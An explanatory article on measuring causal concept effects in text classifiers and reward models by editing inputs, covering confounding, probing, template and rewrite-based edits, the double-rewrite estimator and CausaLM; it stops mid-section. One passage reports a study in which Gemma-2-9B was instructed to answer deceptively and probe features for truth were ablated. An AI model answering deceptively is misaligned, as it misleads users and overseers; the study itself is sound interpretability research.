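# Explaining text classifiers by editing their inputs, and the causal mediation analysis behind the method

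## What does editing a classifier's input reveal that comparing averages does not?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, for example customer reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their output using millions or billions of learned numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers which properties of a text determine the output. One way to find out is to change one thing in the text, run the classifier again and compare the two outputs.

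Suppose a sentiment classifier scores reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and gives "We had a lovely room facing the harbour" a score of 0.94. Someone replaces "lovely" with "horrible", and the score falls to 0.08. The replacement is an input edit, and the two versions of the review form an edit pair. They differ in a concept, which is a property of a text that people can name, such as its use of adjectives, its topic or the gender of a person in it. The concept under study is called the treated concept.

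The change in the score, here −0.86, is the causal concept effect for this one review. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) defines the measured effect the same way, as the output for the edited text minus the output for the original. In one example, a reviewer praises a restaurant's lobster and decor but complains about a rude waiter. The edit changes "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" and leaves the comments about the decor and the waiter unchanged.

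### Inside a text classifier

Many text classifiers contain a language model, a neural network trained to predict words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, computes a probability for each possible next word given the words before it. BERT, a Google model from 2018, fills in words hidden in the middle of a sentence.

Both models turn each word into a list of numbers, called a representation, and revise it through a series of layers, adding more information from the surrounding words as they go. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and components called attention heads carry information from one word's representation to another's.

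Developers usually build a text classifier by adding a small classifying network to a language model already trained on a large body of text, then training the combination on labelled examples. The language model turns the text x into a representation φ(x), and the classifying network f turns that representation into the output f(φ(x)). A researcher can therefore intervene on the text or on the representation. Editing the text requires no access to the model's internals.

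### How group averages go wrong

Comparing averages takes less work because it requires no edits. The researcher collects texts, splits them into those that have the concept and those that lack it, and subtracts one group's average classifier score from the other's. The difference can be far from the concept's effect on the score, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a classifier scores news articles by this rule:

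score = 0.2 + 0.6 (if the article names politician A) + 0.1 (if it uses positive adjectives)

Suppose also that journalists tend to write warmly about A, so that A appears in 80% of the articles with positive adjectives and in 20% of the others.

| | With positive adjectives | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all articles | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Articles that name A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
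| Articles that do not name A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The group averages differ by 0.46, but swapping the adjectives in any single article changes its score by only 0.10. The remaining 0.36 comes from the politician, because A is 60 percentage points more common in one group than in the other (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). A researcher who took the difference in averages as the effect of adjectives would overstate that effect more than fourfold. If the rule gave adjectives no weight, the averages would still differ by 0.36.

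The politician is a confounder here, something that influences both the treated concept and other features of the text, so that their effects are easily confused. The example is simplified from *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021), which measured the effect of adjectives by altering a classifier's representations. *CausaLM* also describes the reverse confusion, in which a strong correlation between a politician's name and the classifier's output may look like political bias when the adjectives are causing the output.

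A causal graph shows the problem. In such a graph, an arrow from one item to another means that the first may influence the second. In the example, an arrow runs from the politician to the adjectives because the choice of subject influences the choice of words. Arrows also run from the politician and the adjectives to the text, and from the text to the score. The adjectives and the score are therefore connected in two ways. The adjectives influence the score through the text, and the politician influences both the adjectives and the score. A comparison of averages mixes these two connections.

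The do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a notation for keeping them apart. The expression E[score | positive adjectives] is the average over articles that happen to have positive adjectives, 0.78 in the example. The expression E[score | do(positive adjectives)] is the average after someone has put positive adjectives into every article, whichever politician it is about. Acting from outside in this way removes the arrow from politician to adjectives. If half of all articles have positive adjectives to begin with, then half of them name A, and the average is 0.60 with positive adjectives everywhere and 0.50 with none. The difference is the average treatment effect, the mean change in an outcome when a treatment is switched on rather than off:

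ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Here T is the treatment, Y is the outcome, and the result is 0.10. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) applied this standard quantity to classifiers, using the concept as the treatment and the classifier's output as the outcome.

As the lower rows of the table suggest, a researcher can get the right answer without editing by comparing only articles that agree on the confounder. This works when the researcher has recorded every confounder and every combination occurs in the data. Ordinary text often meets neither condition. Topic, author, tone and occasion vary together, and nobody has a complete list of such factors. If A appeared in every article with positive adjectives and in no others, the averages would differ by 0.70, and there would be no matching articles to compare unless the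 researcher created them by editing.

Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the error on a real network, using images simple enough to edit perfectly. Each image showed one bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The researchers flipped the colour of each test bar, changing nothing else. The output stayed the same, so colour had no effect. But TCAV, an explanation method that looks for a direction in the representations that corresponds to a concept, gave colour a score of 1.0. Comparing averages would also have wrongly suggested that colour mattered. With equally many bars of each kind and a network that made no mistakes, the average output (1 for vertical, 0 for horizontal) would be 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones. When the researchers balanced the colours across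 the two classes, TCAV gave colour a score of zero. It failed only when colour was correlated with class, as concepts in text usually are.

### Why a model can take the same test twice

An edit pair allows a comparison that nobody can make in medicine or education. The effect of a treatment on one unit is the difference between the unit's outcome with the treatment and its outcome without it, and nobody can observe both. For example, a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

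Researchers usually estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single pupil. They assign pupils to the two courses at random, so that on average the groups differ only in which course they take. The difference in group averages then estimates the average treatment effect. The adjectives in the news articles were not assigned at random, because writers chose them to suit the subject.

Holland describes a second solution, common in laboratories and in daily life, which is to test the same thing under both conditions, one after the other. A person who flicks a light switch on and off believes that they have seen both outcomes for the same room. This belief relies on two assumptions that would be clearly false for a pupil. The response must not depend on when the test takes place (temporal stability), and the first trial must not affect the outcome of the second (causal transience).

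These conditions hold almost by construction for a trained classifier, because its learned numbers stay fixed after training and scoring one text does not affect the next. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that the fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise for models, because a researcher can produce the output under any intervention on the same text. In practice, however, a company may update a model between two runs, a chat system may carry over earlier messages, and a model that picks its words at random may answer differently even when the text is unchanged. Researchers can address these problems by fixing the model version, starting afresh each time and comparing probabilities instead of single answers.

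Producing the edited text remains difficult, because an edit measures the effect of a concept only if the new version is the text as it would have been had that concept differed and all else stayed the same. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A classifier predicts diagnoses from doctors' notes, and the hospitals that supplied the notes differ both in house style and in how often they see the disease. To learn whether the classifier depends on the hospital, one needs the note that a doctor at another hospital would have written about the same diagnosis. Running the classifier on that note would be easy, but the note does not exist, so Holland's problem still applies to the text even though it no longer applies to the classifier's output.

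Some concepts are easier to edit than others. An editor can find the adjectives in an article and delete or replace them. Changing which politician the article is about is much harder, because the politician also shaped the topics, the events and the other people in it. In CausaLM, Feder and colleagues remark that a classifier could probably still recognise the politician after someone had deleted the name. Deleting the name is therefore a different intervention from removing the politician, and it can have a different effect. Even replacing "lovely" with "horrible" changes the word's strength and frequency as well as its sentiment. An off-target change is any change an edit makes besides the intended one.

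### Other meanings of "counterfactual"

In this method, a researcher chooses a change and measures its effect on the output. Two related lines of work use the same word for something else.

Lawyers and computer scientists who write about automated decisions often use "counterfactual" to mean the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Here one starts from the desired decision and looks for a change that produces it, whereas with an input edit one makes the change first and then observes the output. The purpose also differs, because the applicant wants grounds to contest the refusal or advice on what to do next. An edit that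 leaves the output unchanged gives the applicant neither, but it is still a finding for someone measuring effects, as with the coloured bars.

Looking for the smallest change also requires a way to measure the size of a change. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), this is a problem because different features rarely share a scale. For example, there is no obvious way to compare a rise in income with an extra year in a job. A researcher who has already chosen the edit does not need to make this comparison.

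The word also describes collections of altered examples for training or testing models. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists two early collections, one for sentiment analysis and one for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training on such examples can make a model depend less on a misleading feature. It also changes the model, so any effects measured before training have to be measured again.

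### What probing adds, and what it leaves open

Editing an input is a behavioural test, in which the researcher looks only at what goes into the model and what comes out. Such tests are fast and need few resources, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), but they do not identify the mechanism behind an output. Other researchers have therefore examined the model's internal representations directly, most often with probing classifiers.

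A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from another model's representations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes using a sentiment model's representations to predict whether each word is a noun, a verb or an adjective. If the probe succeeds, the representations contain information about parts of speech. Belinkov argues that this doesn't show that the sentiment model uses the information, because the probe is trained separately and plays no part in computing the sentiment score.

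Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe's ability to recover a property shows that a network uses it. They trained networks on natural language inference with nearly 70,000 sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks tell one answer from another. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from the networks' representations with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes did hardly better on networks trained with mixed tenses, at 80% to 83%.

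Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers replaced these with random numbers in networks trained on the full dataset, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. The networks were small, and transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 have since replaced networks of this kind. But a probe can find information that a model does not use, regardless of the model's size.

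*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) supports the same distinction with an experiment on a larger model, Google's open language model Gemma-2-9B. The researchers instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. They used a probe for truth and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the model's representation into thousands of separate features. They then removed groups of features and counted how many answers flipped.

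Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's own answer flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The probe's features therefore had some effect on the answers, but a feature's weight in the probe was a poor guide to its influence on the model.

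Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to establish that information is present and to suggest hypotheses, and interventions to test whether the model uses that information. Editing the input is one such intervention, but it does not show where in the network the effect arises. To find out, Vig and colleagues combined text edits with changes to individual neurons and attention heads, which let them divide an edit's effect into direct and indirect parts.

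## How are the edits made, and what else do they change?

Researchers edit texts in five main ways. They delete words, swap words for their opposites, fill templates with different names, pay people to rewrite texts, or prompt a language model to rewrite them. The methods differ in cost and in the off-target changes they cause. An invented hotel review will serve as the example:

> My sister found this little hotel, and it was lovely. The wooden beds were comfortable, the breakfast wasn't bad, and we enjoyed every minute. We have already booked again for May.

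### Deleting and swapping words

The cheapest edit is to delete every adjective. A tagger, which is a program that labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, finds the adjectives, and a script removes them:

> My sister found this hotel, and it was. The beds were, the breakfast wasn't, and we enjoyed every minute. We have already booked again for May.

The grammar is now broken in three places. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews has rarely processed anything like "The beds were", so its score may change because of the broken grammar rather than the missing praise. The script also removed "little" and "wooden", which express no opinion, and the review is still positive because the verb "enjoyed" and the second booking also convey sentiment. Both results are acceptable if the treated concept is the use of adjectives, but the edit fails if the concept is sentiment.

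Swapping each adjective for its antonym keeps the grammar intact:

> My sister found this big hotel, and it was horrible. The wooden beds were uncomfortable, the breakfast wasn't good, and we enjoyed every minute. We have already booked again for May.

The edited review now contradicts itself, because it describes a guest who enjoys every minute in a horrible hotel and books again. The swap left "wooden" alone because it has no antonym, but replacing "big" changed a fact about the building. The swap correctly turned "wasn't bad" from faint praise into a complaint, but a script that only replaces positive words with negative ones would have left that phrase unchanged. Both scripts fail on sarcasm. Changing "great" to "terrible" in "Great idea to put the bar under the bedrooms" still leaves a complaint.

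Such contradictions are common. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026) replaced opinion words in product reviews with opposites from a list. Even after automatic filtering, 46.7% of the edited sentences contained conflicting opinions or other inconsistencies. For instance, "The trackpad is nice and smooth" became "The trackpad is poor and smooth".

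Another method was to hide the opinion word and let a language model fill the gap. The edited sentences read better, but only 57.9% had the intended sentiment. The model picks likely words, so it will often replace one compliment with another after "The beds were".

### Filling templates

A template is a sentence with a blank. The hotel review could become the template "<person> found this little hotel, and it was lovely". Filling the blank from a list of names or phrases, such as "my sister" and "my brother", would produce many sentences that differ only in the person. Templates suit concepts that a single word can express, such as gender.

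Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built the Equity Evaluation Corpus this way. They wrote eleven templates, seven with a second blank for an emotion word, as in "<person> feels <emotion>", and four neutral ones, such as "I saw <person> in the market". They filled the first blank with 60 entries:

- 20 first names common among African Americans and 20 common among European Americans, half of each set female and half male
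- ten pairs of phrases such as "my daughter" and "my son".

With 20 emotion words for each of the seven emotional templates, this made 8,640 sentences.

The researchers ran a competition in which 50 teams submitted 219 systems. Each system scored tweets from 0 to 1, either for the strength of an emotion (anger, fear, joy or sadness) or for how positive they were. The teams also had to score the corpus, without knowing its purpose. For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the scores for each pair of phrases, and also compared the average score for female names with the average for male names. For race, they compared the average scores for the two sets of names.

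About three quarters of the emotion systems consistently scored one gender higher, as did 31 of the 36 systems that rated positivity. Race differences were even more common, and most systems gave sentences with African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness and lower scores for joy and positivity.

The differences were small. Among the systems with a significant gender difference, the average difference was at most 0.03, although a single pair of sentences could differ by 0.34. Pairing makes such small effects detectable because the two sentences are otherwise identical. The number of pairs also matters. The gender test used 1,584 pairs, and far fewer systems showed a significant difference on the 44 pairs from the neutral templates, even though the average differences there tended to be larger.

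A template edit has few side effects on grammar, but a name may suggest age or social class as well as race. Averaging over ten or twenty names evens out the peculiarities of single names, though it doesn't remove traits that the whole set shares. Template sentences are also much shorter and simpler than most real texts, which is one reason Feder and colleagues later used an enriched version of the corpus.

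Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned templates and edits into a general testing method called CheckList, modelled on the way engineers test software. It has three kinds of test:

- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the city in a tweet to an airline, and counts a failure if the prediction changes.
- A directional test adds something that should move the score one way, such as "You are lame."
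- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers, with no edit pair.

In late 2019 the researchers tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Changing a location shifted Google's predicted probability by more than 0.1 in 20.8% of tweets, and changing a person's name did so in 15.1%. The figures for Microsoft were 7.0% and 2.4%. Adding a plainly negative phrase raised Google's score by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

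Negation caused the most trouble. Google's service was wrong on 54.2% of sentences like "The food is not poor", and all three services were wrong on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". An edit that adds or removes "not" may therefore reverse the sentiment correctly without changing the score, because the classifier handles negation badly, and it would be a mistake to throw out such an edit.

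Templates can also vary two concepts at once. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model based on BERT statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the male and female names, it wrongly picked the woman 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. The effect of swapping the names depended on the profession, so averaging over both professions would have hidden much of it.

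The main advantage of templates is that people can write many test cases with them. In a two-hour trial with 18 practitioners, those who had CheckList's templates wrote about 200 cases per test and found 6.2 serious bugs each on average, while those without guidance wrote about seven cases per test and found 2.2 bugs.

### Paying people to rewrite

People can repair what a word list breaks. A person whose task is to make the hotel review negative with as few changes as possible might write:

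> My sister found this little hotel, and it was grim. The wooden beds were lumpy, the breakfast was bad, and we regretted every minute. We have already booked elsewhere for May.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected revisions of this kind. They took 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative, and asked two online workers to revise each one, reversing the sentiment while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and were paid 65 cents for it. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam.

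The workers changed much more than adjectives. They turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic", put sarcastic quotation marks around "deep", and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Such revisions can measure the effect of sentiment as a whole, but not how much of that effect comes from adjectives.

The workers also disagreed on what to change. Both workers edited only about a quarter of the positions in a review that at least one of them edited. The share was 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest. A long review therefore has many plausible counterfactual texts, and a classifier may score them differently. Averaging over several revisions of each review would reduce the influence of any one worker's choices.

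Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT to tell originals from revisions, and it was right 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Both sets were half positive and half negative, so sentiment alone could not separate them. Some of the difference between the sets may be unavoidable, because a revised review can combine praise with words that usually occur in negative reviews. "Horror", for example, was correlated with negative sentiment in the original data, and the workers had no reason to remove it.

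Simple classifiers depended heavily on such words. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified 80.0% of the original test reviews but only 51.0% of their revisions, no better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 87.4% on the originals to 82.2% on the revisions. Training BERT on originals and revisions together raised those figures to 88.5% and 95.1%.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make the edits, usually the people who had built the dataset. A contrast set is a small group of texts that closely resemble one test example but usually have a different correct answer. For film reviews, an expert might change "gags are copious" to "gags are hilarious" and "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" to "creates a deep connection". The team made contrast sets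 for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes, but each sentence for a grammar task took about 15.

On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on 488 edited versions, and it classified both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. Members of the team also classified reviews that others had edited. They scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits had not made the task noticeably harder for people.

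Gardner and colleagues advise editors not to look at any model's output while they work, because they would tend to make edits that expose that model's quirks. They also warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning that a wrong answer proves a weakness, but a model that gets every edited text right may still fail on edits that nobody wrote. Accuracy on edited texts also doesn't measure a causal concept effect, because it ignores how much the score changed between the two texts in each pair.

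Both projects kept the edits small. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) object that small edits produce simplistic changes, so they used a language model to make looser rewrites with more varied wording. In some settings, classifiers trained on these rewrites did better than classifiers trained on human revisions. But when edits are used for measurement, a looser rewrite is more likely to change something other than the target. CEBaB, the restaurant review collection from the previous section, used human edits that each target one aspect of a meal.

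### Prompting a language model

The first generators based on language models needed special training or a search procedure. Polyjuice (2021) is a version of GPT-2 trained on triples of a sentence, a code for a type of change, and the changed sentence (McAleese and Keane, *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, 2024). A user enters a new sentence with a code such as "negation" and receives an edited version. For "we enjoyed every minute", a good result would be "we didn't enjoy a single minute".

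MiCE, also from 2021, is one of a group of methods that find the words that most influence a classifier's output and replace them with plausible alternatives. These methods look for a small change that flips the output, as in Wachter and colleagues' loan example, so the classifier's behaviour determines which words change.

A modern language model can make the edit from an instruction alone. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts that specify both the concept to change and the confounders to keep fixed, so the researcher has to know the confounders beforehand. For the hotel review, the researcher might ask the model to make the breakfast worse but keep the beds and the length of the stay the same.

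Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, used no list. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to change one property of a text and nothing else. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews and then rewriting the results cost about $60, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rewrite. At the rate Kaushik and colleagues paid, those 50,000 rewrites would have cost $32,500.

The rewrites were fluent, but GPT-4o did not keep to the instruction. It corrected spelling mistakes without being asked, and it often answered questions instead of rewriting them until the researchers added an explicit warning to the prompt. Asking for a different sentiment in a text that had none gave odd results. GPT-4o rewrote one assistant's neutral question about folding clothes to be positive, then rewrote that version to be negative, and ended up with a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

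### Checking an edit

A useful edit changes the concept, changes little else in the wording, reads naturally and leaves other concepts alone. McAleese and Keane measured the first three properties for five generators, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and a BERT sentiment classifier. They counted how often the edit flipped the classifier's output. They scored the similarity of the original and edited texts from 0 to 1, based on the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the words of a text badly, as it does with strange wording.

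| Generator | Output flipped | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 |
| GPT-4, one instruction | 88% | 0.70 | 277 |
| GPT-4, important words first | 85% | 0.72 | 312 |

HotFlip picks whichever words move the output most, whether or not they make sense. CLOSS picks from words that a language model rates as plausible. Polyjuice and GPT-4 write more natural sentences than these two methods and, unlike them, don't need access to the classifier's internals. On a task where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, however, McAleese and Keane found that CLOSS flipped 99% of the outputs, while GPT-4, given one instruction, flipped only 42%.

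Keeping only the edits that flip the classifier's output is the wrong way to measure a concept's effect. A flip does not show whether the text's meaning changed, and this selection discards the cases in which the concept had little effect. Suppose 100 good edits move the score by 0.5 in 40 reviews and leave it unchanged in the other 60. The average effect is 0.2, but a researcher who keeps only the edits that flipped the output will report 0.5. Checking that the concept changed requires human readers, or at least a classifier other than the one under study.

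Low perplexity can also mislead. A rewrite that cleans up a clumsy review will have lower perplexity than the original, even though the cleanup is itself an off-target change.

The check for other concepts is the hardest, and Rafiuddin and colleagues built their 2026 method, CAVE-ABSA, around it. The method is for aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a classifier rates each aspect of a product separately. In the sentence "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull," CAVE-ABSA finds the words that express the opinion of the battery, rewrites only those, and repairs the grammar. A good edit would be "The battery drains quickly, but the screen is dull." A list of antonyms would be unlikely to produce that edit, because no adjective describes the battery.

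The method then runs six checks. The edit must change the opinion of the battery without changing the opinion of the screen. The new sentence must stay close to the original in meaning and in wording, read fluently, and contain no contradiction such as "poor and smooth". Another program represents the meaning of each sentence as a graph and compares the parts that should be the same. An edit ranks lower if it loses a comparison or cause that was in the original.

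| Method | Target opinion changed | Other opinions kept | Fluency (0–100) | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 76.4% | 61.8% | 51.2 | 46.7% |
| Language model fills gaps | 57.9% | 73.6% | 84.7 | 18.9% |
| Prompt only | 84.8% | 64.2% | 91.3 | 14.6% |
| CAVE-ABSA | 92.4% | 91.1% | 91.8 | 4.6% |

The rewrites in the prompt-only row read almost as well as those from the full method but changed opinions of other aspects far more often, so fluency alone is not a good reason to trust a rewrite. When Rafiuddin and colleagues removed the check on other aspects from CAVE-ABSA, the share of target opinions that changed rose slightly, to 94.1%, while the share of sentences that kept the other opinions fell to 69.6%.

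A classifier, rather than a person, decided whether an opinion had changed, so its mistakes affect these figures. The figures also cover only the edits that passed filtering, which for CAVE-ABSA was 68.9% of the total. If edits to complicated sentences are filtered out more often, an average effect computed from the remaining edits mainly describes simple sentences.

### Rewriting twice

The checks on other opinions cover only labelled aspects, so they would not detect GPT-4o's tendency to correct spelling. Reber and colleagues accept that rewrites have such side effects, and their method, RATE, tries to cancel them out.

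They developed it for reward models. A reward model gives a score to a language model's answer, and developers use the scores to train the language model towards better answers. Like a classifier, a reward model takes in text and puts out a number, so the same method works for both. Let R(y) be the score of text y, let W be 1 if the text has the treated concept and 0 if not, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y in which W has the value w. (R also depends on the user's question, which stays the same throughout.)

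The naive estimator is the comparison of group averages from the previous section:

naive = average of R(y) over texts with W = 1 − average of R(y) over texts with W = 0

The other two estimators compare versions of the same text. For a text that has the concept, they are:

single rewrite = R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a text that has the concept, the single-rewrite estimator compares the original with a version that lacks it. The double-rewrite estimator replaces the original with a version that GPT-4o has rewritten twice, first to remove the concept and then to put it back. For a text without the concept, GPT-4o adds it first and then removes it. In both cases, the researcher subtracts the score without the concept from the score with it, then averages the differences over all texts to get the average treatment effect.

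Averaging only over texts that originally had the concept gives the effect on those texts, which can be quite different from the average effect over all texts. For example, making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the reward more than making an unhelpful answer helpful would raise it.

An example from Reber and colleagues shows why the second rewrite helps. The edit changes whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. The researchers had added typos to the original review.

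| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

With one rewrite, the apparent effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. This is the penalty for typos, because GPT-4o corrected the spelling while changing the first word. With two rewrites, both texts have correct spelling, so the correction cannot affect the difference, which is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

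In another example, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make a review start with a vowel. The second rewrite changed this to "My ex-girlfriend". The relationship had ended in both rewrites, so this change doesn't affect the comparison either.

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimator is correct on average under two assumptions. The proof divides a text's features into the treated concept W, the features Z that rewriting never alters (such as the language), and the features ξ that it may alter (such as spelling).

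1. **The side effects do not depend on the direction of rewriting.** Whether GPT-4o adds the concept or removes it, the new values of ξ come from the same probability distribution.
2. **The side effects add to the score without interaction.** The score is a sum, R = a(W, Z) + b(ξ), so that correct spelling, for example, is worth the same in a positive review as in a negative one.

For a text with the concept, write ξ₀ for the alterable features of the original, ξ₁ for those of the first rewrite and ξ₂ for those of the second. The two estimates are then:

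single rewrite = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + b(ξ₀) − b(ξ₁)

double rewrite = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + b(ξ₂) − b(ξ₁)

The term a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) is the effect of the concept. The single-rewrite estimate also includes an error, b(ξ₀) − b(ξ₁), because original and rewritten texts differ systematically. In the double-rewrite estimate, ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, so b(ξ₂) − b(ξ₁) is zero on average. It may not be zero for a single text, so the method needs many texts.

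### How well double rewriting works

The researchers tested the three estimators on cases with a known answer. They extended the vowel example to a set of film reviews, adding typos only to reviews that started with a vowel and gradually raising the share of misspelt words. The true effect of the first letter stayed at about zero. The naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

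Another test measured the effect of length on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify sentiment. Length should have little or no effect on such a classifier. The researchers drew eleven samples of about 9,000 film reviews each. In the first, half of the reviews of each sentiment were long. In the last, all positive reviews were long and all negative ones short. The naive estimate rose steeply across the samples, as though length itself made the classifier rate reviews as more positive. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate barely changed.

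Reber and colleagues then applied the method to leading reward models. The double-rewrite estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than the naive estimates, which were consistent with developers' widespread belief that these models favour long answers. The researchers conclude that "length bias" may be mostly a product of naive evaluation. They also compared the reward model FsfairX with a model from the company NCSOFT meant to correct FsfairX's biases, including its preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimates, the correction achieved less than it had seemed to, and it may have introduced a penalty for complex answers.

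The evidence for this last finding is weaker than for the tests, because nobody knows the true effect of length on these reward models. The finding depends on the two assumptions holding for rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer. For example, if GPT-4o lengthens answers with padding that lowers their scores, the method will understate how much length raises the scores of answers that are long for good reason.

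### When the errors do not cancel

Side effects often depend on the direction of rewriting. One answer in the sentiment rewrites that Reber and colleagues publish lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. GPT-4o made it negative by listing what the degree "is unable to" do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the original claim, and the reward rose to 0.109. Both rewrites changed the facts along with the sentiment, so neither the double-rewrite estimate (0.070) nor the single-rewrite estimate (0.068) can separate the effect of a gloomier tone from the effect of a different claim.

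Only a case with a known true effect, such as the vowel test, can reveal this kind of error. Varying the mix of texts, as in the length test, would not reveal it. If every negative rewrite comes with a false claim and every positive one with a true claim, the estimate is wrong by the same amount in every sample, so it looks stable.

Side effects can also accumulate. The proof assumes that the two rewrites are draws from the same distribution. This is reasonable for spelling, because GPT-4o corrects nearly all mistakes the first time. But if each rewrite makes a text slightly more formal, the second version is more formal than the first, and the difference does not cancel out.

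The double-rewrite estimate can also be wrong when attributes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Suppose a correctly spelt positive review scores 3, a positive review with typos scores 1, and a negative review scores 0 with or without typos. For a positive review with typos, the true effect of sentiment is 1. The first rewrite makes the review negative but also removes the typos, and the second restores only the sentiment, so the double-rewrite estimate is 3 − 0 = 3, which is the effect for a correctly spelt review. A single rewrite would happen to give the right answer here, 1 − 0 = 1.

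Classifiers that output probabilities are especially prone to interaction, because a review that already scores 0.98 has almost no room to rise. Researchers can lessen the problem by using the classifier's raw score, before the final step that converts it to a probability.

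## How did Feder and colleagues measure the effect of adjectives?

CausaLM, which Feder and colleagues developed in 2020, changes the representation of a text and leaves the text itself unchanged. They thought it was too hard to generate counterfactual texts for most concepts. Language models could not yet do this reliably, and paying people to do it for a large collection would have cost too much. A later method, described in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), generates counterfactual texts with a language model after changing the model's internals.

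The researchers trained a second copy of BERT so that its representations would no longer reveal the treated concept. They then trained one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered copy, and measured how much the classifiers' outputs differed on the same texts.

### Training BERT to forget adjectives

Between BERT's original training on general text and the classifier's training on labelled examples, developers sometimes add a middle stage, in which BERT continues to train on texts closer to the task. CausaLM changes this stage. BERT goes on practising its two original tasks, which are filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Two small networks, called heads, also take in its representations:

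- The treated-concept head predicts the treated concept, and the training changes BERT so that this head fails.
- The control-concept head predicts a suspected confounder, and the training changes BERT so that this head succeeds.

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's predictions are, and training adjusts the network to lower it. The combined loss has one term for each task:

L = L(hidden words) + L(next sentence) + L(control concept) − λ · L(treated concept)

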